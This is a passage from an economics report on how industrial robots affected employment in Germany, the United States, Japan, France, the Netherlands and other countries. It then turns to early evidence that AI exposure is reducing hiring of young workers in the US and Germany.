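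The starting level of robots is a more serious problem. The United States had 1.6 robots per 1,000 workers in 2014, fewer than Germany had twenty years earlier, so the two studies cover different stages of automation. A plant's first robots may take over whole jobs, such as spot welding, while later ones may do smaller tasks in a plant that has already reorganized. Robots could then cause large losses at first and none later, even under the same institutions.

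The evidence for this explanation is mixed. American studies that begin around 2005 find no overall loss of jobs, as it predicts, but the recovery of the car industry could be the reason. In Germany, the estimated effect on total employment is a gain of 0.20 percent for 1994 to 2007 but only 0.07 percent for 1994 to 2014. If anything, the effect became less favorable in the later years, when plants already had more robots. The explanation predicts the opposite, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Industry-level robot data for Germany start too late to show what happened when German plants had as few robots as American ones.

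### Does the German result belong to its period?

German car makers expanded for most of the two decades that the regional study covers, and employment in the industry reached a record in 2018. It averaged 772,900 in 2024, nearly 61,000 below that peak, according to *Workforce developments* (2025) by the industry association VDA. Employment has since fallen much faster. Clean Energy Wire's *German car industry sheds 42,300 jobs in a year amid Chinese competition* reports that 691,500 people worked in the industry in mid-2026, 5.8 percent fewer than a year earlier and the fewest since 2005.

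Manufacturing as a whole is shrinking too. It lost 177,000 jobs in 2025, leaving 6.5 million, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Employment in the manufacturing sector fell by 177,000* (2026). The losses continued in 2026, according to figures from the consulting firm EY reported in trend.at's *Deutsche Industrie steigert Umsatz* (2026). Excluding small plants, there were 140,200 fewer jobs in September 2026 than a year before, a fall of 2.6 percent.

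Until recently, services added more jobs than industry lost. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, industry lost 496,000 jobs and services gained over 2.2 million, according to data from the ifo Institute, an economic research center, in EconoTimes' *Germany's Industry Shed 496,000 Social Security-Covered Jobs* (2026). But in 2025 alone, the sectors outside manufacturing added only 69,000 jobs, and total employment covered by social security fell by 108,000. In October 2026, total employment was 0.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Statistisches Bundesamt's *Erwerbstätigkeit im Oktober 2026 saisonbereinigt gegenüber dem Vormonat leicht gesunken*.

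Robots are probably not the main cause of these losses. German firms installed 8 percent fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, while factory employment fell sharply. Clean Energy Wire points to the slow and uneven shift to electric cars and to cheaper Chinese models, which compete with German ones in Germany and abroad. In a study that appears in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Zahl der Industriebeschäftigten sinkt auf Zehnjahrestief* (2026), the German Economic Institute concludes that foreign trade no longer drives growth in the traditional industrial regions and that automation and cost-cutting now have a stronger effect there. The study does not estimate how many jobs each of these factors eliminated.

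Sales figures fit both explanations. EY found that industrial sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 4.6 percent higher than a year earlier, even though industry employed fewer workers. Automation would let companies produce more with fewer people, but EY attributes the sales growth partly to price increases, along with military spending and AI-related demand.

German factories are cutting jobs today in much the same way as when robots spread. The German Economic Institute found that dismissals are not causing the decline. Since 2019, hiring has fallen much more than departures, so plants are not replacing everyone who leaves. In 2024, people with an industrial job were less likely to become unemployed than workers elsewhere, and less likely than industrial workers had been in 2014. German factories thus seem to protect current workers at the expense of potential new hires even when robots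 are not the main reason for job losses. This makes it more plausible that German institutions influence who bears the losses, whatever their cause.

Manufacturing jobs have also become less attractive relative to other jobs. Their pay advantage for new workers fell from 20 to 10 percent over ten years, so a new worker who fails to get a factory job today misses out on less pay than in 2014.

This is consistent with the regional estimates, which compare districts with each other and don't show that services always replace lost factory jobs nationally. But the estimated gain of two service jobs per robot depends on car-making districts in years when the car industry was gaining customers. Repeating the study for the years since 2014 would show whether robots still bring service jobs when car makers are losing customers. The institute's local figures can't be used to test this, partly because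 privacy rules exclude Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt, two of the three most exposed districts.

The table compares how much each explanation can account for.

| Explanation | What it can explain | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works councils and job protection | Incumbents staying; perhaps steady local spending | Higher retention in plants with councils | Growth of business services |
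| Exports | Why robots led to expansion in Germany | Gains mainly in car districts; trade with China and eastern Europe ruled out | Why robots outside car making did less harm |
| Car industry | The German service gain; about a third of the gap | Separate estimates for car robots | The remaining gap, which may be chance |
| Robot making | A few service jobs | Large German robot exports | Almost all of the gap |
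| Outsourcing | Factory losses and service gains in Germany | More outsourcing nationally; no direct test | The gap in total employment |
| Aging | Early adoption; shrinking without dismissals | Faster aging in Germany | New service jobs for entrants |
| Wage restraint | Cheap services and competitive exports | Slow growth in labor costs | Higher service wages in exposed districts |
| Different measures | Part of the size of the gap | Alternative German estimates stay near zero | The large American loss |
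| Different period or stage of automation | Possibly the sign of the German total | Weaker service growth since 2025; mixed evidence on stages | Why the gap is already present before 2007 |

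## What do robots' effects in other countries say about institutions?

Whether a country has institutions like Germany's seems to be a better guide to who loses from robots than to how many jobs remain. In the Netherlands, which has works councils and strict dismissal rules, workers whose tasks robots can do mostly kept their jobs but fell behind their colleagues in pay. In Japan, where large firms have long offered secure employment, robots did not reduce the share of people with a job. But in France, where the law also makes dismissal difficult, employment fell in the industries and regions that used more robots. Few of the studies behind these findings use the same method as the German and American ones, so most of the comparisons are rough.

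### What the institutional explanation predicts

If institutions explain the German result, incumbent workers in countries with similar institutions should also keep their jobs when firms adopt robots. And if those workers' steady pay keeps local shops and builders in business, total employment should hold up too.

No country studied so far has the same institutions as Germany. Dutch firms with 50 or more employees must have a works council, but the council has no say over individual dismissals, most of which need approval from a public agency or a court. In France and Spain, sector agreements cover most employees, and employers must consult elected committees but can usually overrule them. About a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts in the 1990s and early 2000s, so firms could shed many workers easily. Denmark has strong unions and apprenticeships but lets employers dismiss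 people at short notice. Japanese unions bargain firm by firm, but large firms traditionally keep their regular staff until retirement.

### Seventeen countries together

The American losses do not seem typical of rich countries. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots raised annual labor productivity growth by about 0.37 percentage points and lowered product prices without significantly reducing total employment. But they found that low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

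This is an average across countries with very different institutions, including the United States, so it does not show whether institutions mattered. It also covers only 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing, according to the two economists' earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015). A study of robot-using industries would miss most of the American losses, which were outside manufacturing.

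The results also depend on which industries are compared. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, found the effects on productivity, prices and low-skilled workers when they compared industries that adopted many robots with industries that adopted hardly any, but not when they compared the heavy adopters with one another. Car making and farming differ in many ways besides their use of robots, so the original estimates may reflect some of those other differences.

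### Japan: more robots and more factory jobs

Japanese factories installed robots in large numbers in the 1980s, earlier than factories anywhere else. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied the effects from 1978 to 2017. Their instrument was the price of robots, which fell at different rates for different uses. They could not use robots in other countries as an instrument because no country was ahead of Japan.

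For each industry, they calculated

log robot price of industry i = Σₐ (share of use a in i's initial robot spending) × (log price of robots for use a).

In 1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46 percent of their robot budget on welding robots and 7 percent on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3 percent on welding robots and 76 percent on assembly robots. The price of welding robots then fell faster than the price of assembly robots, so car plants had a stronger reason to automate, regardless of how their sales were changing.

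Across 13 Japanese industries, a 1 percent fall in the robot price led firms to use 1.54 percent more robots and employ 0.44 percent more people. The productivity effect therefore outweighed the displacement effect. Industries with cheaper robots produced more and sold the extra output domestically. Adachi and colleagues found no sign that exports grew. An industry can therefore use robots to expand without exporting more, although exports may still have mattered in Germany.

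Adachi and colleagues also estimated the effect on commuting zones to compare Japan with the United States. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, percent | +1.94 (0.95) | −1.66 (0.41) |
| Share of people with a job, points | +0.12 (0.21) | −0.39 (0.09) |
| Hourly wages, percent | +4.02 (0.86) | −0.77 (0.15) |

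In the exposed Japanese zones, population grew by 1.75 percent, almost as much as employment, so robots seem to have attracted people to these places, perhaps from other parts of Japan, rather than created work for residents without a job. Average working hours also fell by about 2 percent. The evidence that Japan avoided the American losses is stronger than the evidence that robots raised Japan's national employment. The gap between the two countries in the share of people with a job is about half a percentage point, a little over twice its standard error. With only 13 industries, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

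An earlier Japanese study by Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American regional method to the robot federation's data. It found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, but a positive one between robots and manufacturing employment.

Japan and Germany both avoided a large overall loss of jobs, but in different ways. In Japan, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised manufacturing employment by 5.9 percent and had no clear effect on other sectors. In Germany, manufacturing employment fell while service employment grew. Japan had no obvious counterpart to whatever created new business service jobs in German car towns.

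Adachi and colleagues suggest that Japanese institutions helped by making workers more willing to accept robots. Workers had long-term contracts, pay that rose with seniority, and unions organized by company rather than by occupation. A welder whose pay depends on years of service, and who expects the firm to find him other work, has little reason to oppose a welding robot. Firms could then automate early and expand. This explanation is plausible, but Adachi and colleagues did not test it, and the regions they compared all had the same national employment practices.

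### Why adopting firms can grow while their industry shrinks

Most research on other countries compares firms instead of regions. It usually finds that firms with robots grow, but as with the American plants, they may grow by taking business from their competitors.

Suppose an industry has ten factories like the one in the car-frame example, each with 100 workers who make 1,000 frames a week. Two of them buy robots and now need only 60 workers for every 1,000 frames. These two cut their prices, and each now sells 1,800 frames a week, mostly by taking customers from the other eight. The lower prices also attract some new buyers, so the industry's total sales rise by 2 percent.

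| | Frames before | Frames after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factories with robots | 2,000 | 3,600 | 200 | 216 |
| Eight factories without robots | 8,000 | 6,600 | 800 | 660 |
| Whole industry | 10,000 | 10,200 | 1,000 | 876 |

Employment rises by 8 percent in the factories with robots and falls by 17.5 percent in the others. A study comparing the two groups would correctly report that employment grew by 25.5 percentage points more in the factories with robots, even though the industry as a whole has lost 124 of its 1,000 jobs.

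A regional study would count the 140 jobs lost at the eight other factories as well as the 16 gained, because the shift-share method treats every town with a factory in the industry as exposed. Growth at Spanish or French firms that use robots therefore isn't directly comparable with the American regional losses.

If the eight factories without robots were abroad, the country with the robots would gain 16 jobs and lose none. This is one way exports could have made robots look harmless in Germany.

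### France and Spain: the competitors' losses

French data show both sides of this process. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but these firms employed a fifth of the workers. Their hours of work grew by 10.9 percent more than at similar firms in the same industry, but labor's share of their value added fell by 4.3 percentage points, and production workers became a smaller part of their workforce.

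To measure the effect on competitors, the French study compared firms in the same main industry that also sold products in other industries. A firm faced more competition from robot users if it sold more in markets where they had a large share. When robot users' market share was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent.

The total for an average industry combines the two effects. Large adopters grew less than small ones, so the calculation uses a gain of 3.5 percent, which gives more weight to large firms, instead of 10.9 percent:

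- adopters' growth: 20 percent of jobs × 3.5 percent = +0.7 percent
- effect of competition from adopters: −3.9 percent
- industry employment: −3.2 percent.

This total is uncertain. The margin of error for the competition effect alone allows anything from almost no change to a fall of about 6.5 percent. The calculation also omits jobs that higher productivity might create in other industries, which the German regional study partly captures.

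Other studies of France found opposite effects on employment. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Aghion, Antonin and Bunel that found job losses in French regions with more robots, the closest match to the German and American evidence. Aghion and other co-authors later found job gains, even for unskilled production workers, but they measured investment in equipment that included machines other than robots. Together, the studies specifically of robots suggest that France lost jobs to them despite its protective labor law.

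Spain has the longest record of robot use by individual firms. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive, so the researchers gave more weight to similar firms that did not buy robots. Within four years, adopters had raised output by 20 to 25 percent and employment by about 10 percent. No group of workers, including the low-skilled, lost jobs at these firms.

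Firms without robots did much worse. Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot users make half of an industry's sales, the other firms lose 10 percent of their jobs compared with firms in an industry that has no robots. More of them also close. The industry as a whole may have shrunk. The robot users' 10 percent gain would offset the other firms' loss if each group employed half of the industry's workers, but that gain is measured relative to firms that were losing jobs, so the robot users' true growth may have been smaller.

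Dismissal law can do little about these losses. It may keep a welder employed at a plant that automates, but it offers little protection at a competitor that goes out of business.

### The Netherlands: secure jobs, weaker pay

Dutch data provide a better test of what happens to individual workers. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used customs and trade records for 2009 to 2020 to identify firms that used robots, then linked those firms to tax data on their employees. Of 46,914 firms, 218 adopted robots, but these employed almost 7 percent of the workers. Compared with similar firms, adopters increased output by about 15 percent and hours of work by 4 percent.

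Here too, firms without robots lost work when their competitors adopted them. When competitors' robot adoption rose by one standard deviation, a firm without robots cut hours by an estimated 6 percent. A much smaller decline would cancel the gains elsewhere, since growth of 4 percent in firms with 7 percent of the workers adds only about 0.3 percent to total hours.

The Dutch study defined workers whom robots could replace in three ways: blue-collar workers in routine jobs; workers in occupations whose titles include tasks that robots perform, such as welding or painting; and workers with little education. The table shows how their employer's adoption of robots affected these workers' hourly pay, in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

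| Workers at risk | Without following individuals | Same person over time | Relative to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar routine workers | −5.4 (1.5) | −0.8 (0.8) | −2.3 (0.8) |
| Replaceable occupations | −6.1 (1.4) | −1.4 (0.9) | −2.6 (0.9) |
| Little education | −6.9 (1.2) | −1.3 (0.7) | −3.4 (0.8) |

The first column exaggerates the effect because robot-adopting firms already employed different kinds of people. Tracking the same people over time shows a fall in pay of about 1 percent, which could be due to chance. The last column shows more conclusively that workers at risk fell behind others at the same firm, whose pay rose by about 1.5 percent.

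Few of them seem to have lost their jobs. The share of routine blue-collar workers in employment fell by 0.8 percentage points, which is also within the margin of error. Acemoglu and colleagues think that strict Dutch dismissal rules may be one reason. But they excluded retired people, so the estimate would miss anyone who retired early because of robots. They also found worse effects for workers aged 55 and over, and for women.

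However, a 2023 Dutch study of automation in general by Bessen and co-authors found that workers in replaceable tasks suffered losses on average, as Findeisen and colleagues report. Earlier work by Bessen's team had found that employment and revenue grew faster at Dutch firms that automated. A firm's growth therefore doesn't reliably show how its existing workers fared after it automated.

These losses may be compatible with the institutional explanation, even though the Netherlands has works councils. German machine operators also lost pay, although robots made incumbents more likely to stay at their plant. Institutions may have protected jobs better than pay in both countries. No regional study shows whether the Netherlands also avoided a fall in total employment, so the Dutch evidence cannot test that half of the explanation.

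### The Nordic countries

Danish firms that adopted robots expanded output and replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and skilled technicians, according to a 2019 study by Humlum that Koch and colleagues summarize. Humlum estimates that robots caused about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990. Denmark's apprenticeships and strong unions were therefore not enough to prevent that fall. But production workers' share also fell at German plants that adopted robots, and it can fall without anyone losing a job.

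Denmark could be an especially useful test because it combines strong unions with weak protection against dismissal. If dismissal law kept incumbent workers at their plants in Germany, Danish incumbents should have left more often than German ones. If training and unions mattered more, Danish incumbents should have stayed or moved quickly to similar jobs elsewhere. Humlum linked workers to firms and robots, so the records needed for this comparison exist.

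Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on two of Denmark's neighbors: a Norwegian study that found harm to less-educated workers and a Finnish study that found none to low-skilled workers. Norway and Finland have similar institutions, so a better explanation for the difference may be that the Finnish study covers many kinds of advanced equipment.

### Direct comparisons between countries

Researchers have rarely tested whether institutions change the effect of robots. Findeisen and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of only one earlier study of this question, the comparison of German regions with strong and weak unions. In December 2025, the Dutch study still described the role of institutions as a question for future research.

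*Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) summarizes two European studies. One of them, by Chiacchio and co-authors (2018), applied the American regional method to several European Union countries, including Germany. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the American effect. So robots may do less harm in Europe than in the United States, but European institutions in general do not prevent that harm. If the average effect for these countries is negative and Germany's is close to zero, some of the other countries must have done worse than Germany.

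Reljic and co-authors (2023) divided European countries into groups and found that robots raised manufacturing employment in some of them but not in others.

| Group | Countries | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden | Positive |
| Service-oriented | Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Slovenia, the United Kingdom | Positive |
| Periphery | Other countries in the study | No benefit |

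The core group fits the institutional explanation well, since most of its members have strong unions or wide-ranging pay agreements. But the United Kingdom and Ireland also gained, despite weaker job protection and little sector bargaining. The core countries also make more advanced products and sell them around the world, which could explain their gains even if labor institutions had no effect. Even in countries that gained, the new jobs went to managers and technicians rather than manual workers.

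China would be a sharper contrast because workers there cannot form independent unions, but it adopted robots too recently for a fair comparison with the German results. Adachi and colleagues show that Chinese robot use began growing rapidly only in the 2010s, and that in 2016 China still had fewer robots per worker than Japan, South Korea, the United States or the large European users. A job loss in China could therefore reflect either weak labor representation or an early stage of automation.

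### What the combined research shows

Several teams have done meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and look for reasons why results differ. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. Both average effects were close to zero. Journals and researchers seem to have favored negative wage results, but correcting for this did not change the conclusion.

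*Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) also found no clear evidence of a sizable average effect on wages across 2,586 estimates. Tier's master's thesis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of robotics upon labour employment*, found little evidence of a clear average relationship between robots and employment across 2,438 estimates.

The average effect mixes studies of firms, industries and regions, so it may combine the growth of firms that adopt robots with the losses of their competitors without weighting either correctly. Even an average near zero can hide large effects in particular places. Guarascio and colleagues found that harmful effects were concentrated in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

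The American result stands out even in this large body of research, so we might ask what went wrong in the United States rather than what protected Germany. But many American estimates use the same data and much the same method, and Guarascio and colleagues warn that researchers often copy influential studies, including the one by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Dozens of similar estimates are therefore weaker evidence than dozens of independent ones would be.

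Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots have raised productivity slightly at best, much less than Graetz and Michaels found. This is puzzling because, if robots saved little money everywhere, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would predict losses for workers in most countries, not mainly in the United States. Schneider also found signs that additional robots raise productivity less, which could help explain why the German estimates became less favorable after 2004, when plants already had many robots.

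### How well do institutions predict the pattern?

The table compares each country with what the institutional explanation predicts.

| Country | What it shares with Germany | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Works councils, sector agreements, dismissal protection | Workers at risk mostly kept their jobs but fell behind in pay | Good for incumbents; total employment unknown |
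| Japan | Secure jobs in large firms | No fall in the share of people with a job | Good for the total, but factories gained instead of services |
| France | Sector agreements, dismissal protection | Industry and regional employment fell | Poor |
| Spain | Sector agreements, dismissal protection for permanent staff | Robot users grew and competitors shrank | Unclear |
| Denmark | Strong unions, apprenticeships | Production workers' share of jobs fell | Unclear |
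| United Kingdom and Ireland | Little | Manufacturing employment rose with robots | Poor |

France is the most awkward case for the institutional explanation, because its dismissal law is at least as strict as Germany's. Its defenders could reply that French committees lack the German works council's powers over retraining and transfers, and that fewer French workers have served an apprenticeship. They may be right, since French firms also seldom had their own staff program computer-controlled machines. But if only the exact German combination of institutions works, comparisons with other countries can hardly test the explanation.

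Austria would be the best place to test whether institutions or the car industry better explains the German results. It has works councils with real powers, sector agreements that cover nearly all employees, and a large apprenticeship system, and many of its factories supply German car makers. A regional study there could follow the German method closely. If Austrian districts that make car parts gained service jobs but districts with other robot-using industries did not, the car industry would look like the better explanation. If employment did not fall in either group, the case for institutions would be much stronger.

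## Does early evidence on AI show the same difference between the countries?

So far, AI has not produced a difference between the two countries like the one robots did. Employment has held up overall in the occupations that AI could change most, and in both countries the warning signs are among people at the start of their careers. Losses seem much larger among young Americans than among young Germans, but the studies measure them so differently that the true gap could be small. Nobody has established how much of the losses AI caused.

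### The gap in American payroll records

Most of this research ranks occupations by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, describe the most widely used index. It counts a task as exposed if a language model such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks that would also need additional software count half:

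AI exposure = share of tasks exposed to a language model alone + ½ × share exposed only with additional software.

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could speed up three of them by itself and another four with added software. The second group counts half, so the occupation's exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Like robot exposure, this score is a prediction and doesn't measure whether any bookkeeper uses AI.

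Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied the index to records from ADP, a company that processes payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure. After November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is

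1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. Young people are less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total. Employment among young people across all occupations fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones.

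The decline came from employers hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and for young people this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Base pay for young people in exposed jobs hardly changed relative to other workers' pay, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

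Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI. They used an Anthropic index that classifies conversations with the company's Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Where people mostly worked with the model, young workers did no worse, and workers in their forties did slightly better.

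One possible reason for the difference by age is that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customers need careful handling.

### How much of the American gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, partly because the results depend on whether they account for education. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 percent after the researchers accounted for each occupation's share of college graduates. The smaller figure is more accurate if graduates were having trouble for other reasons, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, and the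 larger one if AI harms graduates because it has learned what colleges teach.

The exposed occupations had also diverged from the least exposed ones before ChatGPT, gaining about 13 percentage points on them between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office staff, unlike waiters, could work from home. They have since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom, but that reversal was complete by late 2022. The decline continued for more than three years afterward, so the end of the boom can't explain most of it.

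The gap may be this large only among ADP's customers, many of which are large firms. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records for the same years. The survey estimate is within the margin of error of zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. Some young people who would have joined ADP's customers may also have found similar jobs at other employers.

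Government records of employers and their workers support the larger estimate. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares groups of employers by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

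Tucker found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can return to normal without the industry regaining any of the lost jobs. If an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 300 a year, its hiring rate is 30 percent. If it then shrinks to 880, 264 hires a year produce the same rate.

Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Tucker calculates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not for the sudden drop in hiring. Some of the trends she studied also shifted at the start of the pandemic. In the ADP data, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate.

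The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, has a simpler explanation. Its *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that a low hiring rate is a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and that high-tech industries have not had large job losses from AI. A general hiring freeze hurts people who don't yet have a job more than people who do. It could also hurt exposed occupations more, since many of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which a freeze affecting mainly new graduates would not explain.

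American studies mostly find that AI has had no effect on employment when they look at workers of all ages. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarizes research by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. It also summarizes a study by Johnston and Makridis, which found that employment had grown more in exposed sectors, although the data end in 2024.

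### What German data show

The main German estimate comes from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency. The IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) reports how full-time employment has changed since 2022 in occupations with high and low AI exposure.

| Age | Growth in highly exposed occupations minus growth in less exposed ones, percentage points |
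|---|---|
| 20–29 | −1.2 |
| 30–39 | almost +6 |
| 40–64 | about +5 |

The negative relationship for workers in their twenties is not statistically significant, but it is getting stronger. IAB considers the weak economy much more important. Employment of people in their twenties fell 4.2 percent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations concentrated in struggling sectors.

IAB found a clearer warning sign in manufacturing and in occupations that few graduates enter, where young workers' employment did worse if AI exposure was higher. This is surprising because graduate occupations are more exposed on average. The pattern is similar in the American data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment grew in the least exposed and shrank in the most exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Among occupations with mostly graduates,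 young people's employment fell whether exposure was high or low. The average for all occupations may therefore understate how much reason someone training as an office clerk has to worry about AI.

The ifo Institute reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than IAB from a similar pattern. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduces an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of young people starting their careers is falling while total employment remains stable. The ifo Institute attributes this to AI, but a slump would also hurt entrants first, so we can't tell from the difference between age groups alone whether ifo or IAB is right.

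Few German employers blame AI for their decision not to hire entrants. *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (ifo Institut, 2026) describes a survey by the ifo Institute and the job platform Stepstone in which 29 percent of German personnel managers said they were not hiring any entrants. Only 4 percent of these managers, or about 1 percent of all those surveyed, gave AI and automation as a reason. The survey probably misses some indirect effects. If AI lets a team of five do the work of six, its manager may say the team doesn't need another employee without thinking of AI as the reason. Still, given such a low figure, AI is probably not the main obstacle for young Germans.

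These studies count jobs, whereas Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, followed individual German workers from 2017 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They measured exposure by the share of job advertisements in a worker's occupation and region that listed AI skills. Because local employers may want AI skills for reasons that also affect pay, they predicted this share from demand elsewhere in Germany, much as the robot studies used robot adoption in other countries.

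Storm and colleagues found no clear effect on the average worker's employment or earnings. When the share of advertisements asking for AI skills doubled, experts, who hold the most complex jobs, earned 0.65 percent more, or about €400 a year. Other workers earned up to 0.3 percent less. The lowest-paid tenth worked eight fewer days a year and earned 3.9 percent less. So not all German workers who already have jobs are safe from AI, although the estimates for separate pay groups are only suggestive. The study compares the same workers over time, so it doesn't cover people whom no employer hired.

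### Why 19 percent and 1.2 points are not comparable

The two headline estimates differ in almost every respect, so they don't show that AI has harmed young Americans sixteen times as much as young Germans.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | IAB |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 20–29 |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Measure | Shortfall from the level that equal growth would have produced | Difference between two growth rates |
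| Occupations compared | Two most exposed fifths with the other three | Highly exposed with less exposed |
| Economy | Employment growing | Long industrial slump |

The difference in units matters least. The American gap is 19 percent, or 21 percentage points when expressed as a difference between growth rates. The different end dates matter more because the gap has been widening. The American gap was 15 percent by July 2025.

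The choice of ages has a large effect on the results. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of American occupations was 17.9 points for workers aged 22 to 25 but only 4.8 points for those aged 26 to 30. If the younger group made up 40 percent of the two combined, the gap for everyone aged 22 to 30 would be about 10 points (0.4 × 17.9 + 0.6 × 4.8). A study that groups all workers in their twenties together can therefore miss much of what happens to the newest workers.

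The state of each country's economy affects the comparison because less exposed occupations serve as the baseline. Suppose that young people's employment in exposed occupations falls by 5 percent in both countries. In the United States, less exposed occupations grow by 10 percent, so the gap is 15 points. In Germany, where they include many factory jobs, they shrink by 4 percent, so the gap is only 1 point. The German estimate then suggests little harm, despite the same percentage decline in exposed occupations, because employment in less exposed occupations is falling too.

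According to ifo Institut's *Deutsche Industrie verlor seit 2019 fast eine halbe Million Arbeitsplätze* (2026), German industry has shrunk, while most of the country's new service jobs have been in health care, social work and public administration. Exposed office occupations may therefore have done well compared with production work for reasons unrelated to AI, which could explain why German workers over 30 did so much better in exposed occupations than in others.

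The American figure may also be too high for the country as a whole. The household survey's gap of 2.2 points is close to the German 1.2, and neither is distinguishable from zero. If researchers applied one method to national records in both countries, the American gap might turn out to be several times as large as the German one, or about the same size.

### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

The Nordic countries have unusually complete records, strong unions and wide-ranging pay agreements, yet the results differ across the three countries. This suggests that institutions like unions and pay agreements don't determine how AI affects entrants.

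Swedish results resemble the American ones on a smaller scale. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used monthly records of all employees to compare occupations within the same employer. If a bank loses business, this comparison shows an effect only if some groups shrink more than others, such as young analysts more than young cashiers, and not if the bank cuts all its staff equally. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to other occupations at the same employers. The decline was 4.9 percent for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of those over 50 rose 1.3 percent.

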